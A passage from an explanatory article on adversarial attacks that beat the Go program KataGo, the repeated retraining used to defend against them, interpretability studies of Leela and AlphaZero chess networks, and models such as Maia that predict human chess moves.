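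The repaired networks learned to beat the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against KataGo's May 2023 network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas it had won 97% against the unrepaired network with the same amount of search.

### Three meanings of robustness

Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, use three standards for a successful repair, and whether 47% counts as a success depends on the standard.

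A program is human-robust if it never loses in a way that an ordinary player would have avoided. An all-knowing observer could test this by handing a few of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if there is any moment when that person would reliably and deliberately do much better. The observer chooses the moment, so the person doesn't have to see the trouble coming. The improvement must be deliberate because a beginner's habits, such as capturing stones that are already dead, can spoil an attack by luck.

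Training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more computing power per move than its victim. Experiments can only set an upper limit on it, because someone may find an adversary that takes less computing power to train. For a win rate of 50%, it is never more than the computing power used to train the victim, because repeating that training would produce an equal opponent.

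Inference-compute robustness is how little extra search a program needs to overcome an adversary. Tseng and colleagues compare this with the extra search it needs to overcome a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If it needs much more against the adversary, it is bad at correcting the mistakes the adversary exploits.

### A gift of two stones

The team's first new attack, on KataGo's December 2023 network, didn't use rings. In this constructed example, KataGo is White (O) and plays next, and the outer white stones are safe.

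```
3  O O O O O O O
2  O X X X X X O
1  . O . X . X O
   A B C D E F G
```

The black group is dead. It has one eye, at E1, and if Black tries to make another by playing C1, White connects at A1. But if White plays C1 first, Black captures two stones by playing A1. White now needs to capture the A1 stone by playing B1, but that would recreate the position in the diagram, and the superko rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. So White has to play elsewhere, Black plays B1, and the group lives with eyes at C1 and E1.

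White's move at C1 is pointless even without the superko rule, because recapturing would only restore the original position. KataGo had trained with the rule, and one of its network's inputs marks moves that the rule forbids. But that input can't directly show the problem before White plays at C1, because White's recapture becomes illegal only after Black has taken the two stones.

The adversary that learned this trick won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which this network is already superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. The trap takes only a few moves to work, so a longer search usually finds it, which makes the attack much weaker when KataGo uses many visits. According to FAR AI, people find the attack hard to learn because it requires more precision the more KataGo searches. Kellin Pelrine, the Go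 expert who had beaten KataGo with the cyclic attack, won a game with this one when KataGo used a single visit.

### New rings for old

Tseng and colleagues also revisited the cyclic attack, training one adversary against a series of KataGo networks released in late 2023. The adversary learned to build almost the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's extra training had taught it to counter most other shapes.

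In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of its 200 games at 512 visits. The team then trained another adversary against the May network. It used a longer, larger ring and won more often than the previous cyclic adversary had before the repair.

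| KataGo network | Cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |

The adversary with the larger ring also did better than the earlier one against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The earlier adversary had therefore probably learned a poor version of the attack, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't show that KataGo had become easier to attack. The team stopped training the newer adversary while it was still improving, because generating games against KataGo with so much search takes a lot of computation.

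None of these networks is human-robust. A person can defend against the cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. This is easy because the small group has few liberties and cannot escape. A person can avoid the gift attack just by keeping the two stones.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repairs used a small number of positions and came months apart. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive version, starting from the unrepaired KataGo network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo.

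With 256 visits, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it could still beat all the earlier adversaries. But it rarely won every game, even though the adversary played poorly by normal standards, and it remained vulnerable when it searched very little.

The adversaries kept finding new versions of the cyclic attack. One built a small living group inside the ring, and another built a very large one. Two later adversaries set up kos there (fights in which the players take turns capturing a single stone). The last used a small diamond of stones. A person who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all.

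The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the ninth KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The extra training had also made KataGo about 107 rating points weaker in ordinary play, though it was still far above human level.

The team trained a separate adversary because one that had taken part in all nine rounds might have had an unfair advantage. The new adversary started from an early version of the original that hadn't yet learned to use rings. It won 81% of games against the ninth KataGo at 512 visits. It leads KataGo into building a ring held together by bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a one-point-wide gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally very secure, since the owner can answer a cut at either point in the gap by playing at the other.

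The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo connects it, which fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many adversary stones in atari.

This attack mostly stopped working when KataGo searched more, winning only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. A third adversary, which passes for its first few moves, won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits and 5% when it used 4,096. The adversaries used 600 visits to KataGo's 512, but that small advantage alone doesn't explain their wins. With only 64 visits, these two and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of their games against the networks they had trained on.

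The nine rounds did help. Two new attacks failed against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits, while the original attack had beaten the unrepaired network 72% of the time at ten million visits. But the ninth adversary's 42% win rate shows that KataGo was still vulnerable at high visits, and the two new attacks may have failed only because they hadn't found the right method. The original adversary had made little progress for hundreds of days of computing before it suddenly improved.

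### What an attack costs

The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much computing power as the ninth KataGo, but most of the ninth KataGo's total came from KataGo's original training. Tseng and colleagues count 28,296 GPU-days for the ninth KataGo, where a GPU-day is a day's work for one V100 graphics processor. About 21,700 of these went to the original training and more than 6,000 to training the adversaries KataGo practised against. Retraining KataGo itself took only 282 GPU-days over all nine rounds.

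Defending took more compute than attacking, because a defender has to find the attacks before training against them. Finding them took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, 18 times as much as the retraining. The separate adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, about five times as much as the retraining alone.

The heavy computation required also limited the experiment. From the fifth round to the eighth, the adversaries trained only against versions of KataGo using between 4 and 64 visits, and three of them did badly against versions using more. KataGo therefore spent several rounds practising against weak attacks. More rounds with stronger adversaries might have produced a better defence.

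The repairs increased the compute needed to attack KataGo mainly when it searched a lot. At 256 visits, the separate adversary won more than 60% of its games after about 500 GPU-days of training. The original adversary had needed more training than that to learn to exploit the unrepaired network.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that had lost to the cyclic attack probably all used convolutional networks, which work mainly from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues tested whether this caused the losses by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of transformer originally designed for images. Their network divides the board into blocks of two by two points.

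The program learned from self-play, much as KataGo had, but without special starting positions. It learned more slowly than a comparable convolutional network. The team estimated its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating a human had reached, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. It won two of three games against strong professionals.

The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, beat this one in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After more training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The extra training took 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the 563 used to train the transformer.

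The retrained adversary also did well against a small convolutional network that the team had trained in the same way for comparison, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may have been slightly more robust.

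The transformer had only 16 layers, which may be too few to follow a ring around a large board. It was still highly vulnerable on a smaller 13×13 board, though, and the team built an 11×11 position with a ring that it misjudged at 512 visits. A much deeper transformer might do better, but changing the type of network is clearly not enough by itself.

In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested a network that combines the two designs, with seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. They trained this network and a purely convolutional one of ten blocks on a million games between strong human players. Both networks then played the original cyclic adversary 720 times, starting from 24 positions in which the adversary had already set up a ring. The adversary won 70% of its games against the convolutional network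 and 24% against the mixed one.

This is a large difference, and the mixed network was also the stronger player in ordinary games. But 24 starting positions are a narrow test, since 30 games from one position may all depend on the same judgement. Ju and colleagues also didn't train a new adversary against their network. The pure transformer had lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary before the adversary adapted, so a good score against an old attack is weak evidence of how a network would do against a new one.

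### Ways to do better

Each of these repairs worked much better against the attack it was designed for than against the next one. Wu describes the difficulty in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The result of a capturing race can depend on how many liberties each group has, which liberties the groups share, how large their eyes are, whether there is a ko, and how many groups are involved. If ten such features each had only two possible values, there would be 1,024 combinations. A person can understand the idea of a ring from a few examples and apply it to most of these combinations, but KataGo seems to need examples of many of them.

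One proposal from Tseng and colleagues is to train against a much larger variety of attacks. They think this might work because KataGo learns so quickly to defend against any particular attack. Most of the effort goes into finding the attacks, so they suggest looking for faster methods. One candidate, latent adversarial training, disturbs the values inside a network directly, so developers don't have to find an input that causes each failure. The number of possible variations of an attack is a serious obstacle, though. In the nine rounds, learning to stop one version of the ring did not protect KataGo against the next.

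Their second proposal is to replace simple self-play with a method that keeps many different players. In one method, PSRO, each new player learns to beat a mixture of the earlier ones, so a program that could win with rings would stay in the mixture until the others had learned to stop it. The team also suggests DeepNash, which approximates a Nash equilibrium and has worked in Stratego, a board game with even more possible lines of play than Go. Neither method guarantees that any player will discover rings. Diversity hardly helped AlphaZero with fortresses, although its players weren't rewarded for finding each other's weaknesses.

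Dropping self-play doesn't fix the problem either. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned only from human games, and it still lost most of its games to the cyclic adversary. Large rings in danger of capture are rare in human games too, so the lack of examples may matter more than whether the training games come from humans or self-play.

The third proposal is a defence that updates while the program is in use. All the attacks so far were trained against a fixed copy of the program, and a program that changed after each loss would be harder to train against. But it would still lose the first few games. Anyone can download KataGo, so an attacker could also develop an attack in secret on a private copy, unless that copy's own updates were good enough to stop it.

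### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In the Go Magic interview, which is undated but followed the research on cyclic attacks, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because some unusual combination with a large enough ring will make the network fail. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes training against blind spots as continuing through 2025. It warns that one strong network that competitive users trained privately may lack some of the latest fixes, and that Go networks in general are weaker than usual when very large groups or capturing races are involved.

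KataGo's networks have changed a great deal since Tseng and colleagues' tests. By May 2024, KataGo had already begun releasing a larger and stronger type of network, which the team didn't attack because their software would have needed more work to run it. The update log on KataGo's training site lists another very strong large network in April 2026 and the first official support for transformers in July. In August, the project uploaded its first transformers to the main training run and began using them for self-play. By September, the strongest reliably rated network was a transformer.

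According to the log, the transformers are stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks, but cyclic groups don't appear in it. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a new adversary was trained against any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, so there is no measured win rate for the current versions. They should do better than the 2024 transformer if they were trained on KataGo's special starting positions, because that program wasn't. Games against the old adversaries wouldn't show whether the current versions can resist a new one, because KataGo's May 2024 network beat the old adversaries too and still lost most of its games to a new one.

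## Why neural networks miss what amateurs see, 2022 to 2026

KataGo learned to handle one kind of ring of stones after another through retraining, while a person who understands one kind can usually handle the rest. Researchers have attributed the weakness to the way the network counts liberties, the rarity of large rings, the convolutional design and self-play, and more than one of these explanations could be right.

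### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu suspects that KataGo counts a ring's liberties more than once because of how convolutional networks pass information. A count has to travel along a group one stone at a time. Wu suggests that the network learned something like the following rule. At each stone, it adds that stone's liberties to the count arriving from one side and passes the total to the other side. It then estimates the whole group's liberties at that stone by adding the stone's own liberties to the counts arriving from both sides.

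The rule works for a line of stones. Suppose 16 stones in a row share a single liberty, next to a stone in the middle. Every stone to the left of that stone receives a count of 1 from the right and 0 from the left, which add up to the correct total.

If the ends are joined to make a ring, the stone opposite the liberty receives a count of 1 from each direction, so its total is 2. The counts keep moving, and after 16 steps they return to the stone beside the liberty, which adds the same liberty again and sends out a 2. The table shows that stone's total.

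| Steps | Line of 16 stones | Ring of 16 stones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 3 |
| 32 | 1 | 5 |

The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks of layers, enough to pass a count around this ring at least twice. To avoid the error, a network would have to track where each count came from, which is harder to learn. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings appear in almost every game.

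Wu tested the idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement went away. Wang and colleagues made even smaller changes, such as swapping the colour of one stone. In two of their pairs of positions, breaking the ring didn't change any group's liberties, which groups were dead, or the best moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions in each pair very differently.

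This is strong evidence that the closed loop matters, but it doesn't show that miscounting causes the failure. A network that had learned to treat large loops as safe would give the same results.

Some facts also fit badly with a literal version of the counting idea. KataGo often rates a ring as safe until the move before its capture. By then the ring should have three liberties or fewer, at least if its stones are all directly connected, and KataGo's input marks stones with one, two or three liberties. KataGo also seems to misjudge rings with one stone missing, where a count shouldn't be able to continue past the gap unless the network treats the two ends as connected. Before the adversary learned to use rings, it captured other large groups that were short of liberties, so rings may be the worst case of a wider problem.

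Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, even if some details were wrong. He also thought the network had kept its faulty rule because rings were so rare in its training.

### Too few examples

Wu estimates that large rings in danger of capture arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only once every few years and is usually reported in Go news. A program whose counting rule fails only on such rings will almost never lose a game because of it, so training does little to correct the rule.

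Even if a vulnerable ring arose in only one game in 10,000, KataGo's 56 million self-play games would have included 5,600 games with one. But the same network plays both sides. If it rates the ring as safe, the side that could capture it may not try, and the game may end without revealing the mistake.

KataGo's response to extra examples supports this explanation. Its evaluations of many ring positions changed greatly within two months of Wu's first repairs, although those repairs affected only a tiny share of its games. Wang and colleagues also compared three convolutional KataGo networks that differed in size and design. All three improved against the original adversary at about the same rate for a given amount of training data, which suggests that the supply of examples mattered more than the differences between the networks.

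KataGo kept losing to new variations of the ring attack after nine rounds of training against it, and a shortage of examples doesn't explain those losses. People rarely see vulnerable rings either, but they can count the liberties of a group of any shape.

### Convolution and self-play

The cyclic attack also worked against the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, so the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Wu had said before the test that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The result doesn't rule out his idea about counting, since a transformer could learn a different rule that also fails on loops.

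With convolution ruled out as the sole explanation, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program whose only opponent matches it in strength and chooses moves the same way may explore too little. It can then get stuck with a method of judging groups that works in games against itself but fails on groups that form rings.

They didn't test this explanation. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network, which learned only from human games, also had the weakness. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be deep learning more generally.

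The evidence best supports a combination of causes. Networks tend to learn rules that fit the positions they train on, and neither self-play nor human games contain enough vulnerable rings to expose a bad rule. Self-play probably makes this worse, because neither player has learned how to attack a ring.

### What a ring changes inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues also looked for the fault inside the network. Each main layer of the KataGo network they studied produces 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each point on the board. They compared these numbers, called activations, for a position with a ring and a nearly identical position without one.

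They used three such pairs: one they constructed, one from a human's game against KataGo, and one based on a game against the adversary. The ring was dead in the first two and safe in the third. As a check, they added a fourth pair in which the ring was already broken and the change did not affect it. They also compared nine versions of KataGo, only the last two of which had trained on ring positions.

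On the position from the human's game, the versions of the network were similar up to about layer 11. From about layer 21, the two trained on rings differed sharply from the rest. In layer 26, two or three channels stood out because their values changed across the whole board. The same channels changed when the researchers broke the ring and when they replaced the original network with the retrained one. The change was weaker for the safe ring and absent in the fourth pair.

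These channels are clearly connected with the misjudgement, but they may not cause it. Wang and colleagues point out that the networks start to differ several layers earlier. The channels might just reflect which player the network expects to win, which changes when the ring is broken. This would explain why they responded less to the safe ring. A better test would be to alter the channels directly and see whether KataGo's evaluation improved. The study also found no sign of the liberty counts in Wu's explanation, so it neither confirms nor refutes that explanation.

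### Looking ahead without a search

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that Leela's chess network not only recognises patterns but also does some calculation itself, rather than leaving it all to the search.

In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela's transformer looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers could test this because the transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each square. They turned off search and ran the network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't.

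First, they made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the right answer. They then copied the activations for a single square from the changed position into the network while it processed the original. In layer 10, doing this for the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) had an average effect large enough to lower a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. Apart from the first move's square and the one the researchers had changed, the most influential other square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

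They also found that part of layer 12 often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, had enough effect to cut a 50% probability of the correct move to 18% or less.

Researchers trained a probe, a small separate model that tries to read information from a network's activations. It identified the square of the player's next move in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% with a network that had random weights.

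Together, these tests are good evidence that Leela's network takes future moves into account. They don't show that it compares several lines of play, as a search does. The puzzles were also unusually suitable for detecting look-ahead, because Jenner and colleagues kept only those that Leela solved and that seemed to need calculation.

### Good moves that the network drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network's failures by working out which move it would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the correct move but the final layer gave a different one. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles".

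They collected 8,648 such puzzles, using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them and ended in checkmate in 45.6%. In 68.3%, the network played a quiet move instead.

A middle layer could have picked the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on puzzles the network got wrong. The effects were similar to those for solved puzzles but somewhat smaller. A probe could read the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The network therefore seems to have calculated at least part of the solution in many of the puzzles it failed.

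The researchers suspected that a general preference for safe moves had overridden the calculation. Using Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation terms, they found that the early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while the later layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king. When they adjusted the second-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

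On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed but failed 129 it had previously solved. It solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than recover answers that earlier layers found and later layers lost. Puzzle solutions are often aggressive moves, so a push towards such moves may help even when the network hasn't found the solution.

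The final layer's preference for safety discards some winning sacrifices, but the layer makes the network a much better player overall. In a tournament between players that each used the moves preferred by a different layer, the final layer was rated 2,268 and the second-to-last 1,670.

Training on more of these positions would probably correct the mistakes. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. They think these positions probably never came up in training. As with rings in Go, training did not correct a pattern that usually works but fails in these positions.

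Search corrects these mistakes much more easily than it corrects KataGo's. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after its own choice, so the search only has to try the correct move to get a better evaluation. KataGo's value network misjudges the ring itself, so its evaluations don't help the search until the search comes close to the capture.

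### A missed checkmate in one

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network in a position where White's queen can checkmate in one move. Without search, the network gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture.

When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, the probability rose to 91.7%. They got almost the same result by leaving the pawn on the board and suppressing the part of the network that detects it. They suggest that the pawn made White's position seem secure, which made the network less sensitive to a quick win.

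The pawn clearly affected the choice, but the reason is less certain. Lin and colleagues thought the network gave too much weight to the protection of White's queen. Suppressing the part of the network they associated with this raised the checkmate's probability by less than four percentage points, so their explanation accounts for little of the pawn's effect. This is also only one position, and the full engine would easily find the move, because its search would try a move with a 28.8% probability almost at once. A person who checks every capture for checkmate would also find it, regardless of the pawn on g2.

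### Human ideas in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that AlphaZero's understanding of chess overlapped a lot with that of humans, even though it had never seen a human game. This is evidence against the idea that these networks fail on easy positions because they understand the games in a completely alien way.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" (2022) used trained probes to read familiar ideas from AlphaZero's network, such as whether a king was in check or a player could capture the enemy queen. For many of these ideas, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 steps into a training run of a million, then improved quickly. The network's implied piece values also moved close to the ones beginners learn.

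Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion and a co-author, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought it first learned what the pieces were worth and later improved most at judging attacks on the king. Human players often learn in a similar order.

A probe shows that the network contains information, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. Most of the human ideas appeared in the first half of the network, and much of what the later layers do remains unexplained.

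In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people didn't already have. They searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve and it matched AlphaZero's games better than human games.

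Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these patterns. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kinds.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their overall score rose from 25% to 47%. But the study used few puzzles and had no comparison group, and it counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues add that the players may have improved simply because the first round prompted them to look for stranger moves.

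In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to e3. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas usually belong in a position and so overlook others. If so, grandmasters and Leela's network can both miss exceptions because they rely on habits that work in most games.

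### Recognising and counting

A popular explanation for these failures is that people understand patterns while engines can only calculate. This explains fairly well why alpha-beta engines fail in fortress positions.

KataGo misjudges rings of stones even though its network is itself a pattern recogniser, and not all of its patterns make sense to people. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), Go players examined the combinations of stones that were important to a value network's output. Some fitted ordinary Go knowledge, but others puzzled the players. For example, the network counted one set of three stones in White's favour and an overlapping set in Black's.

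An amateur can save the ring by counting liberties, the empty points next to a group's stones. They follow the ring around the board, counting each liberty once, and then do the same for the group inside. If the inner group has fewer liberties, or the same number and it is the amateur's turn, they can usually capture it in time. This calculation takes far less work than searching through possible moves. It works just as well on unfamiliar shapes, whereas the patterns that chess masters recall help much less in unfamiliar positions.

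Some weak players may escape the trap without counting anything. At one stage of the adversary's training, an early version of KataGo resisted it better than later, stronger versions. The team's Go expert noticed that the early version made many seemingly unnecessary defensive moves, including captures that happened to save its large group. Human beginners often play this way too.

Nobody seems to have asked amateurs to think aloud about these positions, as de Groot did with chess players, so it isn't certain how amateurs read them. If they do count, a longer ring should take them longer to judge, but an unusual shape shouldn't make them think the ring is safe.

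## Engines trained to predict human moves and mistakes, 2020 to 2026

Chess players' moves are a record of what they find hard. By 2020, people had played more than a billion games on the free chess website Lichess, which publishes the moves and the players' ratings. A network trained on these games can estimate what people will play in a position, including their likely mistakes.

### The same network with a different goal

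*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, which uses the same kind of network as AlphaZero. Maia's network learns from human games to predict which move a player of a given rating will choose, good or bad, whereas AlphaZero's policy network learns from self-play which moves tend to win.

Maia has nine versions, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1,100 to 1,999, each trained on 12 million games. It predicts a move by running its network once and picking the most probable move, without searching. Adding ten simulations of Monte Carlo tree search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, presumably because the search replaced natural mistakes with better moves.

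The usual test is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's first choice is the move the human played. The Maia researchers left out each player's first five moves, which many people know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. The Maia versions matched between 46% and 53% of the remaining moves. Each did best on players at or slightly above the level it was trained on.

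### Why weakened engines don't play like people

Chess websites usually weaken an engine by limiting how deeply it searches. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested Stockfish at depths from 1 to 15 half-moves, and it matched only 33% to 41% of human moves. Every version predicted the moves of players rated 1,900 better than those of players rated 1,100. The deepest searches were the best predictors at almost every level, even for weak players, who played far worse than those versions of Stockfish.

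Leela, weakened by using copies from earlier in its training, gave similar results. The strongest copy matched 46% of human moves, but no copy was much better at predicting one level of player than another.

A likely reason is that an engine with a shallow search and a weak player make different mistakes. An engine that searches four half-moves ahead will find any checkmate in two moves, however strange it looks, but will overlook a simple threat that takes longer. A weak player may miss the checkmate and still carry out a long plan from a familiar opening. Reducing the search depth lowers the engine's results to the player's level, but its errors still don't depend on what people find familiar.

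### How later models use ratings

Nine separate networks can give inconsistent predictions. For example, they might predict that players rated 1,300 will find a move, players rated 1,400 will miss it and players rated 1,500 will find it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that sorts ratings into 11 categories and learns a list of numbers for each. The lists for the player and the opponent feed into the network's attention layers, so both ratings affect which features of the position count most.

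Maia-2's predictions were much more consistent across ratings than Maia's. Its probability for the correct move rose with every step up in rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for Maia. Changing the player's rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6%.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, which treats a game like a text, with moves in place of words. It represents a rating as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3,000. A rating of 1,000, for example, is 80% of the first and 20% of the second. This lets Allie handle any rating, even one with few games in its training data. Allie also predicts how long a player will think and when they will resign.

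Maia-3 uses the transformer design that Monroe and colleagues also built into Leela. Like Allie, it blends ratings, but between 0 and 5,000. Its input includes the seven previous positions. The table compares the four models on 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues took from Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes.

| Model | How rating enters | Move-matching accuracy |
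|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | Nine separate networks | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | Eleven categories | 52.0% |
| Allie (2024) | Blend of 500 and 3,000 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | Blend of 0 and 5,000 | 57.1% |

The large gain in accuracy after Maia-2 probably comes mostly from different training games and the use of earlier moves, rather than from ratings. Allie and Maia-3 trained on blitz games like those in the test, while Maia-2 trained on slower games. Unlike Maia-2, they also use earlier moves, which can reveal a player's plan. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) found that adding the last 20 moves raised a small model's accuracy by 5.24 points. Even GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, scored 53.7% on Zhang and colleagues' test when given the moves of the game so far.

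### Why nobody should expect 100%

People don't always play the same move in the same position, which limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose players of a certain rating choose one move 50% of the time, a second 30% and a third 20%. Even a model with exactly these probabilities would predict the move correctly only half the time. Maia-3 gets 43% of moves wrong, but it is hard to say how many of these a better model could predict, because nobody knows the highest accuracy possible on real games.

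Accuracy also depends only on the model's first choice. In this example, a model that gave the first move 98% would score the same as the perfect one, even though it would badly underestimate how often people choose the other two. Measures based on the probability the model gave to the move played avoid this problem, and they don't always agree with accuracy. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) found that extra training with clock times and related information raised the average probability of the played move in several tests but slightly lowered accuracy.

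Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, report a more extreme case. They adapted Maia-2 to imitate 16 famous players. Adding search cut its accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%, but brought its overall mix of moves closer to each player's. They warn that the search may just have spread the moves more evenly, so the closer match isn't strong evidence that the search captured anyone's style.

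### Time pressure

The Maia models do not take the clock into account. Maia-3's training data also leave out the rest of a game once a player drops below 30 seconds, which is when many blunders happen. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) adds the time limit, both players' remaining time and the pace of recent moves to Maia-3's design. On about 1.5 million positions from May 2026, its largest model was 1.34 points more accurate than Maia-3 overall, and 4.92 points more accurate when the player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

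The clock explains only part of these gains, because the test included very fast games and time scrambles that Maia-3 had never trained on. On positions like those Maia-3 trained on, the lead was only 0.42 points. To isolate the clock's effect, Dziwniel and Lu trained two smaller models on the same data, one without clock information. Clock information added 0.73 points overall and 2.45 in severe time trouble.

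The clock had a larger effect on mistakes. In real positions from severe time trouble, people blundered 11.6% of the time. Moves drawn at random from the clock-aware model's probabilities were blunders 11.4% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the model without a clock. When the researchers gave the clock-aware model the same positions with plenty of time on the clock, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. A position's difficulty therefore depends on the player's remaining time as well as their rating.

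### Search for the strongest players

Search made Maia worse at predicting the moves of players rated 1,100 to 1,900, but made Allie slightly better at predicting those of players rated 2,300 or more. Allie searches longer where it predicts a person would think longer, with an average of 50 simulations per move. Search also made Allie a much stronger player. Against Lichess opponents rated about 2,500, it performed at a level of 2,528 with search and 2,136 without.

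*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) studied players rated above 2,500. Matilda takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely, gets a Stockfish score for each, and uses a small network to adjust their probabilities. With added information about each player's style, it raised move-prediction accuracy from 61.1% to 68.4% for players rated 3,000 or more. For players rated between 2,500 and 2,800, the gain was at most 0.2 percentage points.

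This comparison makes the change look more sudden than it may be, because in blitz Carlson collected Stockfish scores only for players rated 2,800 or more, so Matilda had no engine scores for most positions below that level. A better test compared two models trained on the same data from players above 2,800, one with engine scores and one without. Carlson's measure of error is high when a model gives the played move a low probability. The engine scores reduced this error by 2.3% for players rated 2,800 to 2,900, 5.1% for those rated 2,900 to 3,000 and 9.6% for those above 3,000.

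Cheating could produce the same pattern, since a player who uses an engine will choose moves the engine rates highly. Carlson removed known bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, but some cheaters may remain. A similar experiment in Go makes it less likely that cheating is the whole explanation. KataGo's scores improved predictions of professionals' moves by about 2% in games from 2014 and 2015, before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and by a similar amount in games from 2025. The scores made almost no difference to predictions of amateurs' moves.

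These results suggest that calculation helps explain how the very best players choose their moves. They don't show that weaker players rarely calculate, because a network trained on enough games may already predict the moves that those players' calculations lead to.

### Predicting blunders directly

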